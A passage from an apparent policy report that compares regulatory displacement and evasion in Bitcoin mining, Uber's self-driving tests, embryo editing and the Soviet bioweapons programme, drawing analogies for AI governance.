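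Enforcement has relied partly on the owners of buildings where miners might operate secretly. In 2022 Shanghai told data-centre operators to search their own sites for mining and sign pledges not to mine (上海市经济和信息化委员会, *关于签署不参与虚拟货币“挖矿”行为信用承诺书的通知*, 2022). Operators who broke the pledge faced higher electricity prices and damage to their official credit record. Small mines with their own power supply are harder to reach this way.

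The government has not relaxed the ban. In February 2026 eight departments replaced the central bank's 2021 notice with a new one, which Xie, Zhang and Li (2026) describe in *Virtual Currency Business Faces a New Round of Sweeping Crackdowns*. The lawyers 廖 and 夏 (2026), in *中国境内虚拟货币监管新规 42 号文的解读与思考*, explain that it still requires officials to find and close existing mines and to prevent new ones, which suggests that officials believe some mining continues. Worldwide hashrate had fallen to about 868 EH/s by late July 2026, but that decline reflects poor profits and the appeal of AI contracts, so it is weak evidence about enforcement in China.

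### What the ban achieved for China

China wanted to reduce its own energy use and emissions, and at first it did. The Cambridge figures imply that even after the rebound, Chinese hashrate in January 2022 was about 44 per cent below its May 2021 level. The ban also ended open mining in a country that had hosted most of the world's mining. If China had kept its April 2021 share, it would have had more than three times as much mining in late 2025 as it apparently did, although that share was already shrinking before the ban.

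The ban's benefits were mostly local, but some of its harms spread to other countries. Less demand for coal power in China may have meant fewer people working in illegal coal mines, and moving Bitcoin mining to Texas would not cancel that benefit. The extra carbon dioxide affected everyone, including people in China. The financial results are mixed. At a meeting in November 2025, officials claimed "notable results" against speculation in virtual currencies but acknowledged that it had resurged, according to the People's Bank of China's *A Joint Meeting convened to Curb Speculations in Virtual Currency Trading* (2025).

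### Why AI developers would find it harder to move

A Bitcoin mine needs only a few technicians, and its machines work independently, so an owner can split the machines among many small sites with little loss. Training a frontier AI model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and a large team of scarce specialists who would not necessarily move with the chips.

Miners also have no results to protect. They announce each winning guess to the whole network and are paid for it. An AI developer's trained model is valuable because others do not have it, and anyone who copies the file can use it, so the developer has to trust the host government and the data centre's operators not to copy it. Miners do not need customers either, because the software pays whoever wins. An AI company that moved abroad would usually still want customers in the country it had left, so an extraterritorial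 rule could still apply to it.

For these reasons, frontier AI would probably relocate more slowly than Bitcoin mining did. Secretly modifying an open-weight model is more like Bitcoin mining, because it can be done with only a few people, modest hardware and no customers.

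## Uber's self-driving tests move from California to Arizona

Unlike China's Bitcoin miners, who had to stop or leave, Uber could have kept its self-driving cars in San Francisco by applying for a permit. Instead, it moved them to Arizona in December 2016. Fifteen months later, one of its test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe. This looks like a small example of the displacement argument, since Uber chose a lax state over a strict one and a death followed.

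### A week in San Francisco

Uber began testing modified Volvos in San Francisco in mid-December, each with an operator behind the wheel. According to Dawid (2016), in *Uber's Self-Driving Cars Leave Hometown for Warmer, and Friendlier Climates*, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) ordered Uber to stop until it complied with the state's rules. Uber refused. California law defined an autonomous vehicle as one that could drive "without the active physical control or monitoring of a natural person", according to Somerville and Sage, in *Uber takes self-driving cars to Arizona after California demands permit*. Uber argued that the permit rule did not apply because its cars still needed a person to monitor them.

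If Uber was right, this was categorical arbitrage. The state treated it as evasion, though Uber acted openly, so the DMV needed no inspectors to find out. Automotive Fleet reported that the DMV revoked the registrations of all 16 cars on 21 December. The DMV also offered to help Uber get a permit quickly, according to The Register's *Uber's self-driving cars get kicked out of SF, seek refuge in Arizona* (2016). Twenty other companies already had permits, according to The Drive. The cars left for Arizona by truck the next day, and Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, welcomed them "with open arms and wide open roads". The move was legal and is a plain example of jurisdictional arbitrage.

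The two states had very different requirements for self-driving tests. The comparison below draws on *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the accident report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigated Herzberg's death.

| Tests with an operator in the car | California | Arizona |
|---|---|---|
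| Permission | A DMV permit | None |
| Operator | Specially trained, and either driving or actively monitoring | Someone, in the car or elsewhere, to direct it if necessary |
| Earlier testing | Required, in controlled conditions | Not required |
| Reports to the state | Crashes, and a yearly count of the times the system disengaged | None |

California's conditions would not have cost Uber much, so Fleischer's comparison of the costs of staying and moving does not explain the decision well. Uber may have disliked the public reports, or not wanted to set a precedent by accepting the state's definition.

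The leakage rate for the first weeks was close to 100 per cent, since the cars that left San Francisco went to Arizona. Later figures are harder to interpret. By March 2018 Uber had 40 test cars and 254 operators at its Tempe centre, but it had announced a partnership with the University of Arizona in 2015 (Kokalitcheva, 2016, *Uber’s Self-Driving Cars Are Headed to This State*), so some of this growth might have happened without the dispute. Uber had also returned to California after taking the permit in 2017, and San Francisco was one of five places where it was testing when Herzberg died.

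### Why the car did not brake

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The Uber car was driving itself at about 44 miles per hour, just under the speed limit. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | What the software took her to be | What it predicted or did |
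|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle | Predicted no conflict with the car's path |
| 5.2 | An unknown object | Assumed it was stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | A vehicle and an unknown object by turns | Assumed it was either stationary or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | A bicycle | Assumed it was stationary, then that it was travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | An unknown object | Planned to steer around it |
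| 1.2 | A bicycle | Recognised an emergency, and suppressed braking for one second |
| 0.2 | A bicycle | Sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown |

Uber's engineers had not designed the software to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The software also discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it reclassified the object, so it registered a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, most of them apparently standing still.

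Uber deliberately added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make its cars brake violently. During the delay, the software checked the hazard or the operator took over. The software could then brake hard only if that would prevent the collision. If it couldn't prevent the collision, it slowed the car gradually and left any further action to the operator, even though harder braking would have reduced the force of the impact.

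The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, but Uber switched it off whenever Uber's software was driving. It did so because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. When Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its system, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, but a British research centre got similar results with a real car and a dummy. After the crash Uber resolved the conflict, changing its radar frequency and running both systems together.

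### An operator whom nobody was watching

The software relied on the operator in an emergency, so her attention was the main safeguard. Phone records show that she was streaming a television programme. She looked down towards her phone for about a third of the time the car was moving, and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start braking and prevent the crash.

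Uber banned phones and pointed a camera at each operator, but managers rarely looked at the recordings. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule and dismissed nine of them. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash.

In the autumn of 2017 Uber began giving one person in each car the work previously done by two, which let it run more cars. Racing would encourage this kind of change, although the NTSB did not attribute it to pressure from rivals. The self-driving unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. It enforced its drug-testing policy only sporadically.

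The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and said Uber had contributed through an "inadequate safety culture". It found that Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs also contributed, as did insufficient oversight by Arizona's transport department. Arizona had no process for examining a company's safety plans before testing began, and the board criticised the state for still having none 20 months after the death.

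### Did the move cause the death?

Without the move, Uber might not have been testing on that road that night. But the displacement argument also assumes that Uber's tests were more dangerous in Arizona than they would have been in California. One death cannot establish that, and most of the evidence suggests that Uber's faults did not depend on where it tested. Its other Volvos used the same software. The switch to a single operator came nine or ten months after the cars reached Arizona, and the NTSB describes it as a company decision. Uber was also testing in Pittsburgh, and Pennsylvania had not yet issued any guidance.

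Requiring a California permit would probably not have revealed the faults either. None of the permit conditions that the NTSB listed concerned emergency braking, pedestrian tracking or the number of people in the car. California did require operators to monitor the vehicle, but so did Uber, and such a rule does little if nobody checks that operators follow it. Crash reports would have given little warning. Uber's cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves since September 2016, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the Uber car.

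Better permit requirements might have prevented Herzberg's death. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require each developer to submit a plan for managing crash risk and inattentive operators, and have experts review it before testing began. Pennsylvania officials said the crash strongly influenced their July 2018 guidance, which calls for either a second operator or enhanced training when testing above 25 miles per hour. The NTSB acknowledged that no comprehensive study had measured how well any state's rules worked.

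The harm was also local. California's decision protected people in San Francisco from 16 self-driving cars for a few months, but exposed people around Phoenix to the same cars.

### Waymo under the same rules

Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, was already testing in Arizona when Uber arrived, and the state's requirements for Waymo were no stricter than for Uber. Waymo also went through California's approval process. CBT News reports that it drove 13 million test miles in California and received seven regulatory approvals.

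In 2025 Waymo researchers compared the company's driverless cars with human drivers over 56.7 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They estimated that the cars had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The estimate is the company's own and covers a mature service in several states, not the Arizona tests of 2018. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that light rules make every developer reckless.

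The contrast gives some support to the premise that rules bind careful developers more than careless ones. Twenty companies accepted California's permit, and the one that refused turned out to have no safety division. But Arizona also attracted careful developers. Its weakness was that it didn't collect the information officials needed to distinguish a careful developer like Waymo from Uber before someone died.

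### The aftermath, and the rules in 2026

Uber stopped all its road tests the day after the crash, and Ducey suspended its testing in Arizona a week later. In December 2018 the company resumed on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, with two people in each car and a top speed of 25 miles per hour. It had rewritten its braking and tracking software, created a safety department and installed cameras that alerted supervisors when an operator looked away. A simulation by Uber suggested that the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

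Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. They charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' supervised probation. Uber had agreed in December 2020 to sell its self-driving unit to a competitor, Aurora.

Arizona wrote its approach into law in 2021. A company that wants to run driverless cars must certify in writing that the cars can stop safely if the system fails, and must give the police a plan for dealing with them. The state still relies heavily on companies' own certifications.

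California has tightened its rules. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes rules that require a developer to test first with a safety driver and then without one before applying to open a commercial service. Each stage requires at least 50,000 miles for a car, and the developer must present a structured case that its hardware, software and operations are safe. The DMV can limit a company's fleet size, speed or location. It is phasing in some of these provisions.

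The same rules ended a ban on testing self-driving vehicles above 10,000 pounds. The ban had pushed testing out of California more clearly than the permit system had, because it left developers no legal way to test these trucks in the state. Many Californian companies tested their heaviest trucks in states such as Texas, according to Carrier Atlas. In August 2026 the DMV issued its first truck permits to Kodiak and to Aurora, which had bought Uber's self-driving unit (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). A trade union had sued days earlier to have the rules repealed.

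### Do firms still choose by rulebook?

Tesla's robotaxis are the best recent test. The company began with a small service in Austin, Texas, where it faced far fewer regulatory barriers than in California, according to NDTV's *Elon Musk's California Robotaxi Plan Faces Roadblock*. San Angelo LIVE!'s *Tesla Launches Steering Wheel-Free Cybercabs in Austin* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Tesla put dozens of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or brake pedal, on Austin's streets.

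Tesla has held a California permit since 2014 to test self-driving cars with a safety driver, but not to charge for rides, according to a DMV statement in ABC7 News' *Tesla's Bay Area Robotaxi launch*. It has recorded 562 test miles since 2016, none of them after 2019, according to CBT News. Its Bay Area service instead runs under the kind of charter permit a limousine company holds, with human drivers assisted by Tesla's software. As of March 2026, Tesla had not applied for driverless permits, according to EVXL's *Tesla’s California “Robotaxi” Is a Limo Service, State Regulator Confirms* (2026).

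Tesla's position resembles the one California rejected from Uber in 2016. The state accepts it from Tesla because it classes Tesla's software as driver assistance, whereas Uber was developing a system meant to drive without help. Tesla has therefore adapted to California's rules without moving its operations. The classification also affects what the state can verify, because Tesla does not have to file the safety reports that Waymo must, as a state official confirmed (Electrek, 2026).

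Lighter rules probably helped Texas, but Tesla also has its headquarters and a factory in Austin. Its technology may also not have been ready for California's process. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who has advised the California DMV, told reporters that "regulators are ready, and they are not". Tesla does not avoid permits everywhere. In August 2026 Nevada approved its application to run up to 5,000 driverless cars around Las Vegas, according to the Nevada Department of Business & Industry's *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (2026).

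Other companies have prioritised California despite its rules. In August 2026, Waymo won approval to expand across the Bay Area and much of Southern California (Maxwell 2026, *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area*). Uber now relies on other companies' self-driving technology. In June 2026, it planned to launch a robotaxi service with the carmaker Lucid and the software developer Nuro in the San Francisco Bay Area later that year, before expanding to Houston in 2027 (Gil 2026, *Houston, We Have a Robotaxi*).

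## Embryo editing and the search for permissive countries

Embryo research is easier to move than a fleet of test cars, since a clinic can freeze an embryo and ship it abroad, and patients will travel. This case is also the closest of the eight to oversight of research itself, because the rules limit what scientists may attempt.

### Two ways to change what a child inherits

Most of a person's DNA is in the nucleus of each cell, but a little is in the mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy. Children inherit mitochondria only from their mothers, and faults in mitochondrial DNA can cause severe, often fatal disease. In mitochondrial replacement, embryologists remove the nuclear DNA from a donor's egg and replace it with the mother's. The child then has its parents' nuclear DNA, but nearly all its mitochondria come from the donor. Embryologists can make the swap before fertilisation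 (spindle transfer) or just after it (pronuclear transfer).

Genome editing alters nuclear DNA. The usual tool, CRISPR, cuts DNA at a chosen point, and scientists use the cell's repair process to rewrite the sequence there. Doctors already treat sickle cell disease this way, in patients whose children will not inherit the change. An edit to an embryo can reach every cell of the future child, including its eggs or sperm, so later generations can inherit it. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025) uses the term "heritable genome editing" only when someone transfers the edited embryo to a womb to start a pregnancy.

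Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) explains why a clinic cannot yet verify its edits to an embryo. CRISPR sometimes cuts in the wrong place, and it often edits only some of the embryo's cells. Before a pregnancy, a clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing, and a good result from those does not rule out errors in the rest.

### Bans, budgets and licences

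A 2020 survey of 96 countries, which Zou and colleagues cite, found none that allowed heritable editing and 70 with clear policies against it. But for embryos that stay in the laboratory, 11 countries allowed editing, 19 prohibited it and 56 had no clear policy. *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* lists China, India, Ireland and Japan among the countries whose prohibitions relied on guidelines, which are harder to enforce than laws.

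No US law specifically criminalises heritable editing, but since 2015 Congress has attached a rider to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) budget that stops the agency from reviewing any application involving embryos with heritable changes. Nobody may offer such a treatment without FDA authorisation, so the rider works as a ban. Another budget rule bars federal funding for research that creates or destroys embryos, but scientists with private money can edit embryos in the laboratory in most states.

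*Inherited regulation for advanced ARTs*, a comparison of how countries have applied existing laws to new reproductive technologies, supplies most of the details below.

| Country | Pregnancy with an edited embryo | Mitochondrial replacement |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Ban through the budget rider | Ban through the same rider |
| United Kingdom | Ban by law | Legal since 2015 under licence, to prevent mitochondrial disease |
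| China | Ban in guidelines from 2003; a crime since 2020 | Ban in guidelines from 2003, for treating infertility |
| Greece | Penalties for altering an embryo's genome | Approval for one trial, against infertility, in 2016 |
| Ukraine | No mention in the national standards | No specific rule; one clinic says the health ministry authorised its trial |
| Mexico | No federal law on fertility treatment | General research rules, which allow fertility experiments only against infertility |

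### An embryo made in New York and transferred in Mexico

John Zhang, founder of the New Hope Fertility Center in New York, treated a Jordanian couple whose two children had died of Leigh syndrome, a mitochondrial disease. According to *Mitochondrial replacement techniques and Mexico's rule of law* (Palacios-González and Medina-Arellano, 2017), his team performed spindle transfer on five eggs. Four grew into embryos advanced enough to test, and only one had normal chromosomes. The mother gave birth to a boy in April 2016, and the news became public that September.

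A member of the team said it had gone to Mexico because the country had "no rules", but Palacios-González and Medina-Arellano at first concluded that the team had broken Mexico's research regulations, because it was trying to prevent a disease, not treat infertility. Zhang's team then published its own account, and the two scholars issued a correction noting that the team had manipulated the eggs in New York, frozen the embryo and shipped it to a clinic in Guadalajara for transfer. On those facts, they concluded that Mexican law did not cover what the team had done. Gizmodo described the arrangement as a legal workaround, because American law blocked the transfer while Mexican rules hindered making the embryo. An ethics board in Mexico had approved the procedure, but no American board had.

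The transfer in Guadalajara was arbitrage, but the FDA treated the work in New York as a violation. In its letter of 4 August 2017, the FDA (2017) cited Zhang's article as evidence that he had made the embryo in the United States and exported it. It also recorded that he had asked for a meeting about a clinical trial on 22 April 2016, about two weeks after the birth. Zhang had later promised not to repeat the procedure without permission, but BioNews reported that he kept marketing it. He also offered it for age-related infertility and told Gizmodo it could cost up to $100,000. The FDA named no penalty in the letter and, according to *Inherited regulation for advanced ARTs*, took no further action in the following years.

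Zhang had worked under lighter rules before. In 2003 a team that included him reported a pregnancy in China after pronuclear transfer. None of the three fetuses survived, and China's health ministry quickly prohibited the technique. After the Mexican case, Zhang's team partnered with the Nadiya Clinic in Kyiv, which had reported a birth from pronuclear transfer in January 2017. The partners charged Ukrainians about $8,000 and foreigners about $15,000. In 2019 their early results showed no benefit for older women with fertility problems, and they recommended against offering these women the technique.

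This record supports the premise that restricted work continues elsewhere, but other teams that went abroad accepted more supervision. The Spanish company Embryotools avoided Spain's slower approval process by running a trial in Athens, which Greece's fertility regulator and a hospital ethics board approved. The team reported at least five births among 25 participants.

### He Jiankui's edited babies

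In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. He had altered the CCR5 gene to try to make the girls resistant to HIV, which their father had. Antonio Regalado of *MIT Technology Review* broke the story just before an international summit on genome editing in Hong Kong, where He was due to speak.

China's guidelines on embryonic stem cell research had prohibited such an experiment since 2003, but they specified no criminal charge or sentence. The main check on He was an ethics committee at his own institution. Zou and colleagues report that the committee did not follow the regulations. They cite a Chinese medical professor's complaint that members of such committees often hold other posts in the institution they supervise, receive no relevant training and answer to no clear authority. Boeing's authorised representatives had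 a similar conflict of interest.

Some scientists abroad knew about the pregnancy before the public did. The Associated Press reported in 2019 that He Jiankui had told Craig Mello, an American Nobel laureate who advised He's company, about it in an April 2018 email. Mello objected but remained an adviser for months. Joy's plan for relinquishment had depended on scientists reporting one another, but in this case disapproval did not lead to a public warning.

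In December 2019 a court convicted He under a general law against practising medicine without a licence and sentenced him to three years in prison. It also fined him three million yuan, about $430,000, and revealed that a third edited baby had been born, according to Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses*. China has since made it a crime to implant edited embryos, and 2024 guidelines describe any clinical research on heritable editing as irresponsible. Stein (2025) reported that He has served his sentence and vows to resume work on gene-edited babies.

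He Jiankui was a Chinese scientist working in China, so his experiment does not fit the term "ethical dumping", which some commentators apply to it. The term means taking research to a country with weaker ethical review. His case is better evidence that a rule without penalties or independent inspection invites evasion than that strict rules abroad push research into lax countries.

### Licensed mitochondrial replacement in Britain

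Britain legalised mitochondrial replacement in 2015 and put it under its existing fertility regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority. A clinic needs a licence and then separate approval for each patient. Only one clinic, in Newcastle, has reported births under the scheme.

The clinic's team published its results in two papers in July 2025. *Mitochondrial Donation within a Reproductive Care Pathway for mtDNA Disease* (McFarland, Hyslop and colleagues, 2025) reported that the regulator had approved all 32 applications it had decided, with four more pending. The companion paper, *Mitochondrial Donation and PGT to Reduce Risk of Mitochondrial DNA Disease*, reported that 8 of the 22 women who had begun the procedure became pregnant. Eight children had been born, including one pair of twins, and one pregnancy was continuing. Five of the children had no detectable faulty mitochondrial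 DNA in their blood at birth. In the other three, 5 to 16 per cent of the mitochondrial DNA was faulty, below the level expected to cause disease.

All eight were healthy at birth and developing normally, but two later had notable medical problems. One had brief seizures that stopped without treatment. The other had high blood fats and an abnormal heart rhythm, which both responded to treatment. McFarland and colleagues could not tell whether the procedure played a part, since that child's mother also had very high blood fats during pregnancy. They now arrange a heart examination for every child born this way.

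Much less is known about the boy from Zhang's clinic. His parents declined further tests of his mitochondrial DNA unless there was a medical reason, and little information has appeared since he was seven months old. Zhang's team had planned to follow him until he was 18, but such a plan is less useful if the family withdraws and no regulator is watching. British families can refuse follow-up too, but the Newcastle programme recorded every referral, including the women who dropped out and the treatments that failed, so other doctors can learn from more than its successes.

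Britain licensed mitochondrial replacement, but the first birth happened elsewhere. Most observers had expected it to happen in Britain, according to *Mitochondrial Replacement Techniques, Scientific Tourism, and the Global Politics of Science*, and Zhang's announcement came as a shock. Under licensing, regulators can also monitor only the uses they permit. Britain allows the technique only to prevent disease, so a couple who wanted it for infertility still had a reason to go to Kyiv, and at least one patient travelled there from Sweden.

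### The companies of 2025 and 2026

Several American companies now want to sell embryo editing, or to find out whether they can do so safely. In August 2025 Cathy Tie became the first founder to announce such plans openly. She told NPR (2025) that her company wanted to do the work "in the light". The table combines Undark's account with that of Ifeng (2026), a Chinese news site that summarised an October *Financial Times* report.

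| Company | Where it has looked to work | Position by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Genomics | The United States, where it wanted Congress to revise the rider | Dissolved after its founders fell out over where to operate |
| Origin Genomics, Tie's next company | Only the United States | Laboratory research |
| Bootstrap Bio | Próspera, a zone in Honduras with loose rules on clinical studies, for possible trials on adults | Closed in late 2025 for lack of money |
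| Preventive | Possibly the United Arab Emirates | Nearly $30 million raised, from investors including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman |
| Nucleus Genomics | The United States, where it funds research at Columbia University | Sells embryo screening for $9,999 and hopes to add editing |

Preventive is the most disputed case. Katherine Long, who investigated it for *The Wall Street Journal*, told KQED's *Bay Area Startups Want to Make Genetically Engineered Babies* that executives had said privately that a couple with a genetic disease was interested in taking part. Preventive's founder, Lucas Harrington, called this inaccurate and said the company would not bring a baby to term until research had shown the method was safe. Long could not establish how the company would divide the work between the Emirates and the United States.

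Others have been more open about going abroad. Max Berry, a cofounder of Nucleostream, suggested at a 2025 meeting in Berkeley that a well-funded group could implant edited embryos in another country within 12 to 24 months. Bootstrap Bio's founder, Chase Denecke, expected the first customers to be parents who travelled to countries with permissive fertility rules. But none of these companies has announced a pregnancy. Tie has chosen to stay under American rules. Origin Genomics announced in March 2026 that it would work only in the United States, with independent ethics review. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) reported that the company was testing its technology on cells in New York.

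In May 2025, three organisations for gene and cell therapy proposed a ten-year moratorium on heritable editing and estimated that the necessary safety research would take "much more than a decade". Congress has kept renewing the rider, though NPR reported in 2025 that some observers thought the Trump administration's support for deregulation and fertility treatment might weaken the ban. Zou and colleagues found South Africa's 2024 guidelines more encouraging in tone than those of other countries.

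### Displacement, but not much of it

Clinics in Mexico and Ukraine reported at least ten births from mitochondrial replacement, more than the eight in Britain. These births count as leakage only if they would otherwise have happened elsewhere, and only the one in Mexico clearly happened abroad because of an American rule. The Ukrainian clinic began on its own, and its reported births include some to local patients. Nobody has counted the treatments that bans prevented, so a leakage rate cannot be calculated.

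Heritable editing has even fewer publicly known cases, only the three children from He's experiment, although CRISPR is well understood and fertility clinics operate all over the world. The true number could be higher, since the third child became known only through the court case. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and technology at Arizona State University, told Undark that the American rider had "held a line" and bought time for debate.

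The bans deserve only part of the credit, because few couples need embryo editing to avoid disease. Most can have several embryos tested and choose a healthy one. A 2019 analysis of 19 genetic disorders, cited by Undark, estimated that editing could help with fewer than a dozen American births a year, in families where every embryo would inherit the disorder. Barnett and colleagues' objection about substitutes therefore applies here. A safe way to raise a child's intelligence would attract far more customers and be a much harder test of the bans, but scientists doubt editing could do this because intelligence depends on so many genes.

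Zhang and He both worked with less independent review than the Newcastle clinic, but we also cannot use these cases to estimate how much risk that added. There have been too few births to compare injury rates, and He used a different and riskier technology. Any harm would fall mainly on the children and, in the case of editing, their descendants. A ban in one country still protects children whose parents would have used a local clinic but would not go abroad.

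### What deters a scientist, and what deters a company

Academic scientists depend on universities for permission, funders for grants and journals for publication, and journals usually check for ethical review first. In 2026 a team led by Dieter Egli at Columbia University reported editing human embryos that it never intended for pregnancy. The federal funding ban did not stop the team because it had money from foreign institutes, a private foundation and a company. No law required an ethics review, but Egli said the team had obtained one. The team also submitted the work to a journal.

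These controls depend on scientists agreeing about what is acceptable. Alexis Komor of the University of California, San Diego, told Scientific American that a "gentleman's agreement" had limited embryo editing in American academic laboratories and that the Columbia team may have broken it. Egli replied that the experiment had revealed toxicity, a reason not to edit embryos without a medical need. The norm against geoengineering research similarly weakened after one prominent scientist broke it. Scientific prestige can also work against restraint, because it goes to whoever is first. He Jiankui announced his result publicly when he could have hidden it.

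A company with investors and paying customers can do without grants and journals. Preventive, for example, raised part of its money from a few very rich people. A company can also hire a fertility clinic in another country, and its founders may not care whether a university would employ them again. Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing scientist at Berkeley who considers embryo editing unethical, said with regret that such companies cannot be stopped.

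Companies face some pressures of their own. The Broad Institute licenses two of the most precise editing methods, and its licences prohibit using them to modify the human germline. The venture capital firm LongGame Ventures told the *Financial Times* that ethical concerns made it unwilling to invest in embryo editing for now. Bootstrap Bio closed because it could not raise more money, and Denecke said few investors understood the technology or how it would earn a return. A company that sells to the public also has to advertise, which makes it easier to find than a secret laboratory. The FDA could read Zhang's marketing, but its warning did not stop him from offering the same kind of treatment in Kyiv.

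## Two treaties broken in secret: germ weapons and CFC-11

The FDA could follow John Zhang's embryo work because he published and advertised it. The Soviet Union kept its biological weapons secret, and the first detailed account from a defector came 14 years after a treaty banning them took effect. Chinese factories illegally made CFC-11, a gas that destroys the ozone layer, for about five years before scientists reported that the air contained more of it than it should have. Both were evasion, since the rules plainly applied to the people who broke them.

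### A weapons treaty without inspections

In November 1969 the United States announced the end of its biological weapons programme, and by 1972 it had destroyed its stockpiles. Britain, which had also given up such weapons, proposed a treaty. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971, when it agreed to negotiate. According to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the text that the two superpowers settled on left out the British draft's ban on research and its system of on-site checks. The resulting Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Countries signed it in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975.

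At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a huge expansion of the Soviet programme. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas 2016) dates the original programme to about 1928 and describes the expansion as a second generation based on genetic engineering. Soviet biologists had their own reason to support it. Their field had fallen behind, and they could bring modern genetics into the country by persuading the military that it was useful.

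The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls the programme by far the largest of its kind. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, including at least seven or eight plants that could start mass production within a year if the leadership expected a major war. Most of the programme looked civilian. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* lists only five microbiological facilities under the Ministry of Defence, while nearly 50 other institutes and plants worked under the cover of the Academy of Sciences, the agriculture and health ministries, and Biopreparat, which supposedly made pharmaceuticals.

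The convention left out two provisions of the British draft, which made this cover much easier to maintain. It did not ban research, so an institute did not break it merely by studying dangerous germs, and vaccine developers study the same germs. It also had no inspections, so foreign governments could not send anyone to find out what the work was for. A government that suspected a violation could complain to the United Nations Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

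Secrecy was also strict inside the programme, and even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to know how the leadership made its decisions. Defectors could therefore describe the laboratories they had worked in, but could not explain why the leadership wanted those laboratories.

### The belief that Washington was cheating

James Miller's prediction that countries would cheat on an AI treaty assumes that each would expect the others to cheat. Some Soviet officials apparently did expect the United States to cheat on the germ weapons treaty, and American agencies had encouraged that belief.

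From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological weapons research. After the November 1969 announcement, they used a double agent to tell Moscow that the American programme was continuing in secret. Leitenberg calls this "incomprehensibly foolish". The National Security Council and the CIA did not learn of it until early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of the year.

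The effect on Soviet policy is uncertain. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas, who wrote a history of the programme together, believe Soviet officials appear to have increased production of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly thought the Americans were making one. Leitenberg is more cautious in his own essay, noting that the disinformation does not appear in Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992 and that Soviet intelligence never located a secret American programme. But those papers are weak evidence about what caused the expansion, because they were written 15 years after it began.

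Inspections could have helped here even if they had caught no one cheating. The United States had converted its weapons facilities, and Soviet inspectors could have seen that for themselves. But that would not have been enough if Soviet leaders wanted the weapons whatever the Americans did.

### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April and May 1979 an anthrax epidemic killed dozens of people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but American agencies suspected that a military laboratory in the city had accidentally released spores. According to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*, the Soviet military hid the cause even from local health authorities, who might have saved more lives if they had known what they were treating. News of the outbreak reached other countries that autumn despite the KGB's efforts to suppress it.

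It took another 15 years to settle the cause. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone running from the military facility to the southern edge of the city. Farther south, livestock had died of anthrax along the same line, which ran parallel to the northerly wind that had been blowing shortly before people fell ill. Bad meat would have made people ill wherever they bought or ate it, and there is no reason those places would line up with the wind.

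The American and Russian researchers also identified the day the spores escaped. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, called the result "definitive proof", according to The Moscow Times' *Anthrax probe points to military lab*.

Much of this evidence existed in 1979, but outsiders had no right to go to Sverdlovsk and collect it. Until they could, the dispute between the American accusation and the Soviet denial remained unresolved. Only an accident had exposed the laboratory, and its routine work would have been invisible from outside.

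### Two defectors and an admission

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the main Soviet institutes, defected to Britain. The following March the British and American governments jointly asked the Soviet Union to end the programme. Over the next year and a half, British and American leaders and senior officials raised it up to fifteen times. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, repeatedly denied that it existed, although Politburo documents show that he knew about it. Leitenberg adds that Gorbachev was politically weak by then, and that the military habitually lied to him too.

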